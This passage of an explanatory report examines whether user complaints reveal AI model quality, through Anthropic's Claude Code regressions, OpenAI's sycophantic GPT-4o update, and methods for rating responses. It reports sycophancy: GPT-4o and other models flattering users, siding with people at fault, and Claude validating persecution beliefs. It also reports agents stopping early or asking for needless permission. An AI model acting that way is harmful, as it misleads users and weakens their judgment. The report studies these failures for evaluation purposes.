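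Anthropic first confirmed two of the bugs on 9 September in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025). It credited "detailed community reports" with helping to identify and isolate them. The company was then still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1.

The users were right that quality had fallen, but some were apparently wrong about the reason. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) notes that the company was also responding to accusations, and Anthropic denied that it ever intentionally lowers quality because of demand. A user can see that an answer is bad without being able to tell which server produced it.

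Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use. It also promised better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy, and added a test for unexpected characters. Mike Hearn, a software engineer quoted by InfoQ, was more struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. A test that checked whether the most probable word remained a candidate might have caught the third bug before it reached users.

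### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Users of Claude Code noticed another decline the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes it to three changes in the product.

| Date | Change | Purpose | Problem | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Shorter waits | Weaker answers | 7 April |
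| 26 March | Deleted old reasoning when a user resumed an idle session | Faster, cheaper resumption | The deletion repeated on every later turn | 10 April |
| 16 April | Told the model to write less | Less wordy output | Worse code | 20 April |

Reasoning effort determines how much a model works through a problem before it acts. Anthropic lowered it from high to medium because of earlier complaints that Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic therefore knew about the loss of quality and judged it worth accepting.

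Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and after more complaints the company changed it back to high. Either default would have left some users dissatisfied, so counting complaints about the current one couldn't show which was better overall.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer to it when choosing the next step. Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, the software deleted it again on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd decisions.

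This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

The third change was an instruction to limit text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions one at a time to see what each did. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

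### How Anthropic came to confirm the decline

Anthropic says it began investigating reports in early March, but that at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. The best-known report came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who filed it on Claude Code's public issue tracker on 2 April. She had analyzed 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file) from 6,852 sessions, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*.

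Her analysis measured what the agent did as well as how its users felt. Claw Times reports that the average number of times the agent read code before editing fell from 6.6 to 2. An automated check for behavior such as stopping early or asking for needless permission found no cases before 8 March and about 10 a day from then through the end of the month. The timing fits the change of 4 March, although the lack of earlier cases is weak evidence unless the check was already running.

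Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the issue and on Hacker News. Laurenzo had estimated that the model's reasoning depth fell about 67% by late February. Cherny pointed out that a recent update hid the reasoning from users' saved transcripts without reducing it, which could have skewed her analysis. He called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users and explained how to choose a higher setting.

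His objection to the reasoning estimate was good, but it didn't explain why the agent read less code before editing. Laurenzo blamed updates in February in the title of her report, before any of the three changes that Anthropic later identified. The postmortem therefore supports her claim that the product had become worse, but not all of her account of when and why.

Nolan (2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*) reported on 14 April that Cherny had defended the lower effort setting as a response to user feedback. Anthropic published its fuller explanation on 23 April. Nolan (2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*) writes that the company's early communications had implied users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit".

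Independent measurements were less clear than the complaints. Dave Kennedy, who heads the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. But the testing company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Those rates are too close to show a decline, although the rate for OpenAI's models was much lower, at around 30%.

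Anthropic promised to have more employees use the same version of Claude Code as the public, to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the tool's standing instructions, and to introduce risky changes gradually. It had also promised better evaluations in 2025, but those promises mainly concerned the servers, and the 2026 faults came from the software around the model.

### What made these complaints useful

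A user who says an assistant has become worse is comparing it with its earlier performance. If the user is doing the same kind of work with much the same expectations, harder requests and advertising don't explain the change. Laurenzo described her team's work as very consistent, which made her before-and-after comparison stronger evidence than a single complaint from a new customer.

The faults were also easier to detect because they persisted. A person may get one bad answer by chance, but a fault that lasts for weeks keeps producing them. In both incidents, early reports looked like normal variation, and Anthropic found the causes only after the reports continued.

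Details in complaints could help distinguish the faults. Nolan reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft research manager, complained of two weeks of sloppy work even with effort set to maximum. The lower default effort couldn't explain that, but the bug that deleted reasoning might have. Another user, replying to bcherny, said that setting effort to maximum had ended the bad sessions, which fits the lower default as the cause.

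Anthropic says that people who used its feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples" ultimately enabled it to find and fix the problems. An engineer can rerun such an example, change one part of the system and see whether the fault disappears. Confirming the fault then depends on the test rather than on whether the user was right to be annoyed.

The number of complaints would have been weaker evidence. Claude was gaining users very quickly in early 2026, so complaints would have increased even if quality had stayed the same. Outages, tighter usage limits and price changes were also annoying customers in the same weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes reports of very different symptoms, which could easily have looked like unrelated complaints.

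Some complaints also continued after the fixes. On 24 April, Nolan quoted a user who said Claude Code had been barely usable for the past couple of days, although Anthropic had resolved all three issues by 20 April. There may have been another fault, or the user may have become quicker to blame the product for ordinary mistakes.

Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". But companies publish postmortems when they find a fault, and rarely when they investigate a wave of complaints and find nothing. So although these two incidents show that users can detect a decline that tests miss, we can't tell from them how often such waves are false alarms.

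### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This tendency to please people by agreeing with them or praising them too much is called sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that OpenAI trains such updates using several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

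OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor more agreeable answers, and the company believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the user-feedback signal gives them 6 and 9. If the feedback signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by:

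(1 − w) × (8 − 6) + w × (6 − 9) = 2 − 5w

The candid answer scores higher when w is below 0.4, and the flattering one scores higher above that. A developer could add user feedback at a low weight, see little harm, and then pass 0.4 with a modest increase. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

It also hasn't shown how much of the problem came from the ratings. The update also included changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that several might have contributed to the problem when combined. It described user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift.

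OpenAI had several chances to notice the flattery before release. Its offline evaluations, which test a model without real users, generally looked good, including those for behavior. In a small A/B test, users also seemed to like the new model, based on thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. None of these measures could reveal the fault if users enjoyed being flattered.

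Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its pre-release checks didn't test for it. It released the model because the numbers were favorable, despite the testers' vague unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

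By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring use and feedback, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. Users did express dissatisfaction once the update reached everyone, and the company thanked those who had spoken up, but this dissatisfaction hadn't appeared in the A/B test, when it could have prevented the release.

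The length of that test may have mattered. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy praise for one business idea but stop believing it after getting the same praise for every idea.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give expert testers' judgments more weight. It also said it would block a release over issues such as deception or personality even when A/B tests looked good. For some updates, it planned an earlier trial in which volunteers would give direct feedback.

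### Experiments with flattering advice

OpenAI's account describes one update that made several changes at once. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of flattery more directly in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US.

For the first two experiments, the team took four personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged each poster to be at fault, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants imagined being the poster and read an AI answer that either supported or criticized what they had done. In one experiment, the team also varied the answer's tone, and in the other, whether participants were told it came from a person or an AI.

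In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers secretly instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

The table shows how much the supportive answers changed participants' ratings, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the answer | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
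|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People rated the quality of the supportive answers about 9% to 15% higher. In the live chat, they were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions. But they also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. Neither a friendly tone nor the belief that a person had written the answer significantly changed these effects on judgment.

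Participants didn't seem to notice the flattery. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues found that people called the supportive model "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. A user who thinks a flattering answer is fair has no reason to complain about it.

The first two experiments give better evidence than the live chat that users preferred a worse answer, because the Reddit verdict provided a standard separate from their ratings. In the live chat, which had no such standard, some participants may have been in the right, and the critical model would still have told them they were wrong.

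The study also compared supportive answers with outright disapproving ones, so part of the difference in ratings could come from dislike of unfairly harsh answers rather than a taste for flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, though they add that users often interpreted neutral answers as approval.

Ordinary models give supportive answers like these without special instruction. The team tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the forum had blamed the poster, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. The forum's verdicts also reflect its users' norms, though a check against other people's judgments gave similar results.

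### High ratings for potentially harmful conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a related problem in real use. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, analyzed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai with a tool that summarizes them without showing researchers the raw text. They looked for conversations that could lead users to:

- believe something false about the world
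- hand over a moral judgment to the assistant
- let it make decisions or take actions that ought to reflect their own values

In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote every message in a romantic exchange, including the emojis, and told users how long to wait before replying. Users appeared to send the messages unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Risky conversations were more common when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health.

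The researchers then examined a separate set of conversations on which users had submitted feedback. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Liu, Zhang and Choi similarly found in public logs that users praised successful jailbreaks, but those users knew what they were asking for.

Topic could explain part of the difference. In OpenAI's data on ChatGPT, conversations about self-expression had a much better ratio of good to bad interactions than requests for technical help. If Claude's users also rate personal conversations more generously, risky conversations would score above the overall average even if the risk itself didn't raise ratings. People who submit ratings may also differ from those who don't.

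The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards. But some users returned to say they regretted sending messages Claude had written. The researchers quote phrases such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the message looked perfect would remain in the data even after the user regretted sending it.

Training on people's preferences may not remove this problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On invented prompts, it sometimes scored the riskier response higher. The researchers suggest that short-term preferences may be a poor guide, but also that some people may want to defer to an assistant.

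### When fewer complaints mean worse answers

The usual evaluations missed the fault at both companies. User feedback helped Anthropic because users disliked how its bugs affected their work, but it misled OpenAI because many users liked how its update changed the answers.

The difference can be put as a ratio:

L = P(complaint | bad answer) / P(complaint | good answer)

A complaint multiplies the odds that an answer was bad by L. With the rates assumed above for misrouted requests, L is 40% / 15%, or about 2.7, so a complaint makes a fault more likely. If flattering answers draw complaints 10% of the time and candid ones 15%, L is about 0.67, so a complaint makes it more likely that the answer was candid.

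The same reversal affects A/B tests. If an update turned 20% of candid answers into flattering ones, the dissatisfaction rate would fall from 15% to 14%. A company that tracked dissatisfied follow-ups, as Cursor does for its coding model, would count this as an improvement. Testing on more users or collecting more complaints wouldn't correct the error, but reviewers might find it by also reading conversations without complaints.

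An update can contain both kinds of fault. If the same update broke another 2% of answers, they would raise the dissatisfaction rate by 0.5 points while the flattery lowered it by 1 point. The dashboard would show a fall from 15% to 14.5%, even though more than a fifth of the answers had become worse.

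## Measuring response quality when dissatisfaction has mixed causes

When complaints are unreliable, a team can still measure quality by rating a sample of conversations and treating each complaint as one piece of evidence. The steps below work for comparing two assistants or testing a fix, and they mainly require raters' time.

### Deciding what to measure

The team should first decide which question it is asking, because the same complaint can count differently under each one.

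| Question | What to measure | How a complaint about a justified refusal counts |
|---|---|---|
| Was the prompt at fault? | How much a clearer prompt improves the same model's answer | As no evidence against the prompt |
| Was the response good? | Whether it meets a standard that doesn't depend on the user's reaction | As no evidence against the response |
| Did the user have a good experience? | What users report, including annoyance | As a bad experience |

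Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, recommends writing down the outcome, the two conditions to compare, the cases they should represent and the sampling plan before seeing any results. The team should also state in advance how much measurement error it will tolerate. This takes little effort, but if the team later changes the prompts, the labels or the detector, it has to check its measurements again.

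### Sampling turns without complaints

Raters who read only complaints can't find the bad answers that users accepted. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 responses in a week and a detector flags the replies to 1,500 of them as dissatisfied. Raters read 300 responses from the flagged group and find 120 bad ones (40%). They read another 300 from the rest and find 30 (10%). The share of bad responses is then:

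0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 10% = 14.5%

Pooling the two samples without these weights would give 25%, because half of the sampled responses came from the flagged group. The estimate implies that about 850 of the week's 1,450 bad responses were outside the flagged group, so a team that read only that group would miss them.

Explicit complaints are also a small part of the evidence that users are unhappy. For *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant for signs of displeasure. They found 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, but only 199 complaints, 187 dismissals and 65 clicks on the dislike button. Another 756 users apparently skimmed the answer, since they sent their next message within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the response. Some of these users may have been happy, which is another reason to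 have someone read the responses.

A sample of difficult cases is useful for finding faults, but it gives misleading rates. Crayton tested the same automatic scorer on deliberately difficult responses and on a balanced sample. Under one prompt, 67% of the scorer's flags were correct in the difficult set, compared with 96% in the balanced set. The samples were small.

The drawback of including ordinary turns is that raters spend much of their time on good answers. In the example above, they read 300 unflagged responses to find 30 bad ones.

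### Rating the response before reading the complaint

Raters should see the conversation only up to the response and give the response a final score before they see what the user wrote next. A rater who has already read "Wrong, it's Sydney" may look for a mistake in "Canberra".

Raters then read the user's follow-up and assign one or more causes for the dissatisfaction: an underspecified prompt, an unfounded expectation, a poor answer, a justified refusal, an over-refusal, a factual mistake by the user, or a preference the user mentioned late. They also need a "can't tell" option, because without one they will guess and readers will mistake the guesses for findings.

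At least two people should rate each response independently, and the team should report their agreement for each cause as well as overall, because they may agree far more often about refusals than about vague prompts. Disagreement matters most when the measured effect is small. In Crayton's study, two raters disagreed on 4.75% of 1,200 labels, but one of the differences between conditions was only 2.3 points, and changing seven of its 600 labels would have erased it.

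Even careful raters won't always match users' feedback. Hong and colleagues asked three people with customer-service experience to judge 50 responses each, half of which had drawn positive feedback and half negative. The raters, who couldn't see the feedback, matched it 68%, 74% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which gives a kappa of 0.32 to 0.48. Some of the mismatches are probably raters' mistakes, and others arise because the user knew something the rater didn't or was unhappy with a good answer. The percentages don't show how many mismatches have each cause, so the raters also need to assign causes.

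At five minutes per response, rating 600 responses twice takes 100 hours. A team can reduce this by having the second rater read only a random subset, but this makes the estimate of agreement less certain.

### Choosing a standard

The best standard depends on the request. Automated tests can check whether code works. An expert can check a medical or legal answer, and a rubric can list what a summary must include. The standard should also include the user's explicit instructions, such as a word limit. If a request is impossible, a response passes if it honestly says what can't be done and offers whatever help is available.

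A language model can apply such a standard cheaply, but the result can depend heavily on which model is used. Hong and colleagues had several models judge whether responses would satisfy users. GPT-5.2 approved 33.5% of the responses written by DeepSeek R1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 93.3%. GPT-5.2 also gave its three highest scores to GPT models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the opposite bias and usually preferred other companies' responses to Claude's. A team using an LLM judge therefore needs to check it against human ratings of the same kind of response.

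Refusals need two scores, one for the share of disallowed requests that the assistant declines and one for the share of allowed requests that it answers. A single score can hide a large change in either, as WildReward's results showed. Raters should apply a written policy, and the report should say which version they used.

It is difficult to find enough refusals and safety problems to measure. Hong and colleagues removed harmful conversations from their data, and only 9 of the remaining 1,000 disliked responses had a refusal or safety problem as their main fault. A team can search all responses for refusals, rate the extra examples and weight them so that they count in proportion to their true share. It has to search requests rather than responses to find disallowed requests that the assistant wrongly answered, because users who got what they wanted seldom complain.

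### Allowing for what users expected

Random assignment to unlabeled versions evens out both expectations and the mix of requests. When the versions are easy to recognize, or the two products being compared have different reputations, the team can ask users a short question instead.

Morabito and colleagues asked about expectations after each task, when the quality of the response could already affect users' answers. For this purpose, it is better to ask users before the response appears how likely they think it is that the assistant can do the task. The team can then compare users who gave the same answer.

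Such questions interrupt users and may prompt them to think about the assistant's limits. Asking a small random share of users limits the interruptions and lets the team check whether being asked changes how often people complain.

### Reweighting to a common mix

Once raters or a classifier have sorted requests by type, the team can calculate what each assistant's dissatisfaction rate would be if both received the same mix:

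D* = Σₖ s*ₖ · dₖ

Here s*ₖ is type k's share of the common mix, and dₖ is the assistant's own dissatisfaction rate for that type. In the earlier example, assistant A did better than B on every type of request but had a higher overall dissatisfaction rate (24.8% against 19.4%). Suppose each had instead received 900 ordinary, 60 impossible and 40 disallowed requests.

| Request type | Requests | A: dissatisfied | B: dissatisfied |
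|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 10% (90) | 15% (135) |
| Impossible | 60 | 80% (48) | 85% (51) |
| Disallowed | 40 | 90% (36) | 95% (38) |
| All | 1,000 | 17.4% (174) | 22.4% (224) |

A now has the lower rate, and it would under any mix applied to both, because its rate is lower for every type. The same calculation works for raters' quality scores.

HCAHPS, the US national survey of hospital patients, already makes this kind of adjustment because some groups tend to give better ratings than others. *Patient-mix Coefficients for October 2026* (2026) gives the formula for a hospital's adjusted score as y′ = y + a₁(h₁ − m₁) + … + a₂₁(h₂₁ − m₂₁), where y is the hospital's original score, h is its average on a patient characteristic, m is the national average and a is the adjustment for that characteristic. For example, patients who had definitely planned their stay are more likely to give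 nurses' communication the top rating, so the adjustment is −4.78 points. Nationally, 20.35% of patients had planned stays, so a hospital where 40% had would lose 4.78 × (0.40 − 0.2035), or about 0.9 points. Other adjustments cover age, education, health and language.

Request types must depend on what users ask, not on how the assistant responds. If a classifier labels a request "impossible" because the assistant said it couldn't help, an assistant that gives up too easily will appear to have received more impossible requests, and reweighting will wrongly discount the dissatisfaction it caused. The two assistants may also have different policies, so the same request for adult fiction could be disallowed for one and ordinary for the other. The team should sort both sets of requests by the same rules.

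Sometimes neither assistant has the lower complaint rate on every type of request. Suppose there are only ordinary and impossible requests, and B draws complaints on just 40% of the impossible ones. A would have the lower overall complaint rate if fewer than 11% of requests were impossible, and B would otherwise. The team should publish the rate for each type so that readers can weight the rates by their own mix of requests.

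Complaint rates for rare request types are also uncertain. B's 95% rate for disallowed requests came from 19 complaints in 20 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. Reweighting doubles the influence of those 20 requests, because disallowed requests make up 4% of the common mix but only 2% of B's own.

### Correcting for detector errors

Raters can read hundreds of turns, while a detector can read every turn in the log. Its count needs correcting for two kinds of error. Sensitivity (q₁) is the share of dissatisfied turns that it flags, and specificity (q₀) is the share of other turns that it correctly leaves alone. If θ is the true dissatisfaction rate, the detector will flag:

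p = q₁ · θ + (1 − q₀) · (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

If a detector with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 17% of turns, the corrected rate is (0.17 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.55, or 21.8%. The earlier correction, precision over recall, gives the same answer for the log on which precision and recall were measured, but sensitivity and specificity are safer to reuse on a new log.

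People have to label some turns by hand to estimate those two figures, which limits how precise the correction can be. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. Suppose the detector is run on 10,000 turns, and its error rates are estimated from 200 hand-labeled turns, 100 dissatisfied and 100 not. The 95% interval around the corrected rate then runs from about 13% to 28%. Labeling four times as many turns by hand would roughly halve the interval's width, while running the detector on more turns would barely narrow it.

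Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Correcting the judge's win rates brought them closer to the rates from human votes for all six models, but the intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide.

### When the correction makes a comparison worse

The formula can mislead when the detector makes different errors on the two systems. Suppose users of A and B are equally dissatisfied, at 20%, and the detector catches 60% of complaints for both. Its specificity is 95% for A but 90% for B, perhaps because B's users write more bluntly even when they're content. The detector flags 16% of A's turns and 20% of B's. If the team applies A's error rates to both, it estimates dissatisfaction at 20% for A and 27.3% for B. The correction widens the false gap from 4 points to 7.3 because it divides every difference by 0.55.

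Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with real models. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

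The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its Youden's J, the measure RefusalBench uses for refusals, was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, out of a possible 1. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong result but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

Another method, PPI++, refines each model's hand-labeled average using the judge's scores on a larger sample. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference. When a judge is this poor, weakening the claim is better than looking for a cleverer correction.

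A scorer can be accurate overall and still make errors that depend on how the user worded the prompt. Crayton's scorer, which flagged unsupported claims about nonexistent films, cities and scientists, agreed with the reference rater on 92% of a balanced sample. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompt wordings, though chance could explain some of that range because there were only 48 responses per wording. But on 300 matched cases, a more insistent prompt raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer and by 2.3 according to the reference rater. The reference rater was also a language model, so neither figure is certain.

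The safest approach is to hand-label a random sample from each system and estimate the detector's errors on each one separately. The team can also have raters compare both systems' answers to the same prompts, which measures the difference in response quality directly. Logged complaints don't allow such a comparison because each user reacted to only one answer.

A detector may also miss more complaints about one type of request than another. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating errors within groups, such as short and long responses, and then combining the corrected results. A team with two assistants and three request types would have six groups. With 200 turns per group, it would need to hand-label 1,200 turns before reweighting the results to a common mix of requests.

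### Testing a fix where it should help

The overall effect of a fix is an average across causes:

average gain = Σ꜀ w꜀ · g꜀

where w꜀ is the share of dissatisfied turns with cause c and g꜀ is the gain for that cause. Suppose bad prompts cause 40% of dissatisfied turns. Rewriting those prompts raises the share of acceptable answers by 30 points and changes nothing elsewhere. The average gain is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 0 = 12 points. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that rewriting has a modest effect on everyone.

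The average can also hide harm. If rewriting gained 45 points where the prompt was at fault and lost 10 everywhere else, the average would again be 12 (0.4 × 45 − 0.6 × 10). The first rewriter could run on every message, but this one would need some way to recognize bad prompts first.

Sorting by cause can also reduce the number of conversations the test needs. The number of answers needed to detect a gain falls with the square of its size, so detecting 12 points takes about six times as many answers as detecting 30. Even after setting aside the 60% of conversations with other causes, the team would need only about 40% as many conversations in total. Raters still have to sort them all, and their mistakes make the gain look smaller. If a quarter of the turns they attribute to bad prompts really have another cause, a true gain of 30 points will look like 22.5.

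Raters should assign causes before anyone tests the fix, so that the results can't influence which causes they assign. As in the earlier tests of rewrites, the same model should answer both versions of each prompt, and the judges should see only the original version.

### Requiring no serious harm elsewhere

For the other causes, and for turns that drew no complaint, the aim is to avoid making responses worse. Sarkar and colleagues had the same aim for their rewriter. The team can check whether a fix meets this aim with a non-inferiority test. They first choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and the fix passes only if the data rule out a loss that large.

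This is stricter than finding no significant loss, and *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) warns against confusing the two. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are acceptable without the rewriter and 74 of 100 with it. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 6. The loss isn't statistically significant, but the rewriter fails if the margin is 5 points, because the interval includes much larger losses. Small studies nearly always find "no significant harm" because they have little chance of detecting any.

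If 80% of answers are acceptable and the fix changes nothing, the team needs to rate about 1,000 answers per version to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 percentage points. With a margin of 10 points, it needs about 250. Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce these numbers. The team should choose the margin based on how much harm would matter, not on how many answers it can rate.

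Spotify uses a similar rule for product changes. *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) recommends releasing a change if it is significantly better on at least one success measure and significantly non-inferior on every guardrail. Guardrails are measures that the change must not harm. For a prompt rewriter, the success measure would be answer quality where the prompt was at fault. The guardrails would be answer quality where the user's expectations were unfounded, where a clear prompt got a poor answer, where the assistant refused, and where the user didn't complain.

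Adding guardrails makes a harmless fix more likely to fail, because it must pass every one, but doesn't make it easier for a harmful fix to pass. With an 80% chance of passing each of four independent guardrails, a harmless fix would pass all four only 41% of the time. Spotify therefore advises lowering the planned chance of a false failure on each guardrail as the number of guardrails grows. To have an 80% chance of passing all four, a harmless fix would need about a 95% chance of passing each.

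*Certifying Model Upgrades* proposes keeping the existing system if the evidence is inconclusive. It also warns that the usual guarantees can fail when a team tries many versions on the same data and picks the one that scores best, so the chosen version needs a final test on fresh conversations.

Even within one group, a stable average can hide changes for individual users. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies "negative flips", questions that an old model answered correctly and its replacement gets wrong. If a rewriter fixes ten answers and breaks ten others, average quality stays the same, but ten people get worse answers than before. The team should count and read these cases.

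In a live test, a user's silence doesn't prove that a fix worked. Hong and colleagues looked at 2,000 complaints and found that more than 83% of the conversations ended without a second complaint, right after the assistant made a poor attempt to fix the problem.

### Using complaints to choose test prompts

A team can also use complaints to choose which prompts to test, without using them to score answers. The team collects prompts whose answers drew complaints, has current models answer them again, and grades the new answers by an independent standard, as OpenAI does in its factuality test. A mistaken complaint then adds an unnecessary prompt to the test but doesn't lower any answer's score.

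UXBench, a benchmark by Hong and colleagues at Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University, applies the idea on a large scale. It contains 7,400 test cases from more than 70,000 logged interactions that users had agreed to share. In the largest part, models write new responses to 4,900 prompts whose original responses drew negative feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 26 models, with 57.1% of its responses rated good. In another part, models reply to 500 users who have just complained. The best model there, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 12.8%.

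The prompts seem hard. Under the same scorer, nine of the models averaged 45.9% on them and 84.1% on Arena-Hard, a widely used set of difficult English prompts. Language could explain some of the gap, because most of UXBench is in Chinese. A random sample of prompts sent to the same assistant would be a better comparison.

But UXBench scores the new responses with a reward model that Hong and colleagues trained on about 17,000 responses with positive or negative user feedback, so the score predicts whether users would like a response. That suits a benchmark of user experience. As a measure of response quality, though, the score has the same weakness that allowed the flattering GPT-4o update to be released, because it depends on user approval. A response could score well because it opens in a pleasant, natural way, and Hong and colleagues found that such openings were common among the winning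 responses.

Only five annotators checked this scorer, using 30 pairs of responses in which it had rated one good and the other bad. On average, their preferences matched its ratings 83.3% of the time, but this doesn't show that the preferred responses were more accurate.

The benchmark's list of failures also leaves out some causes of dissatisfaction that matter here. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled 1,000 disliked responses, and Hong and colleagues grouped and checked the labels.

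| Main fault | Share |
|---|---|
| Too long or repetitive | 34.3% |
| Incomplete | 24.8% |
| Misunderstood the user's intent | 11.5% |
| Factual error | 11.0% |
| Unreliable information | 10.1% |
| Other faults, including refusals | 8.3% |

Every category describes a fault in the assistant or its response. None covers a vague prompt, an impossible request or a user who was wrong, so any such cases must fall under one of these faults. "Misunderstood the user's intent" could include prompts like "Ruleta Casino", and "incomplete" could include requests that no text assistant could finish.

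A benchmark built from complaints about one model also favors models unlike it. If the old model did poorly on long tables, the benchmark will contain many long tables, and a close relative of that model will probably do poorly on them too. Prompts on which only a rival model fails never enter the set. Adding complaints about several assistants would reduce this bias, and adding random prompts would show how the models compare in ordinary use.

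### Objections to separating the causes

Some causes can't be separated even in principle, as in the earlier case of the assistant that falsely claimed to have saved a screenshot. Forcing raters to choose one cause would make the results look more precise than they are, so it is better to report a range. If raters blame the prompt alone in 30 of 100 complaints, and the prompt together with something else in another 20, then bad prompts were the only cause of 30 complaints and contributed to 50 in total.

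The exact share of complaints due to each cause may not matter much to a team with a fix to test. The team can try the fix on each group of complaints, including the mixed one, and see where the answers improve. The shares of complaints that different fixes would resolve can add up to more than 100%, because two fixes might each resolve the same complaint.

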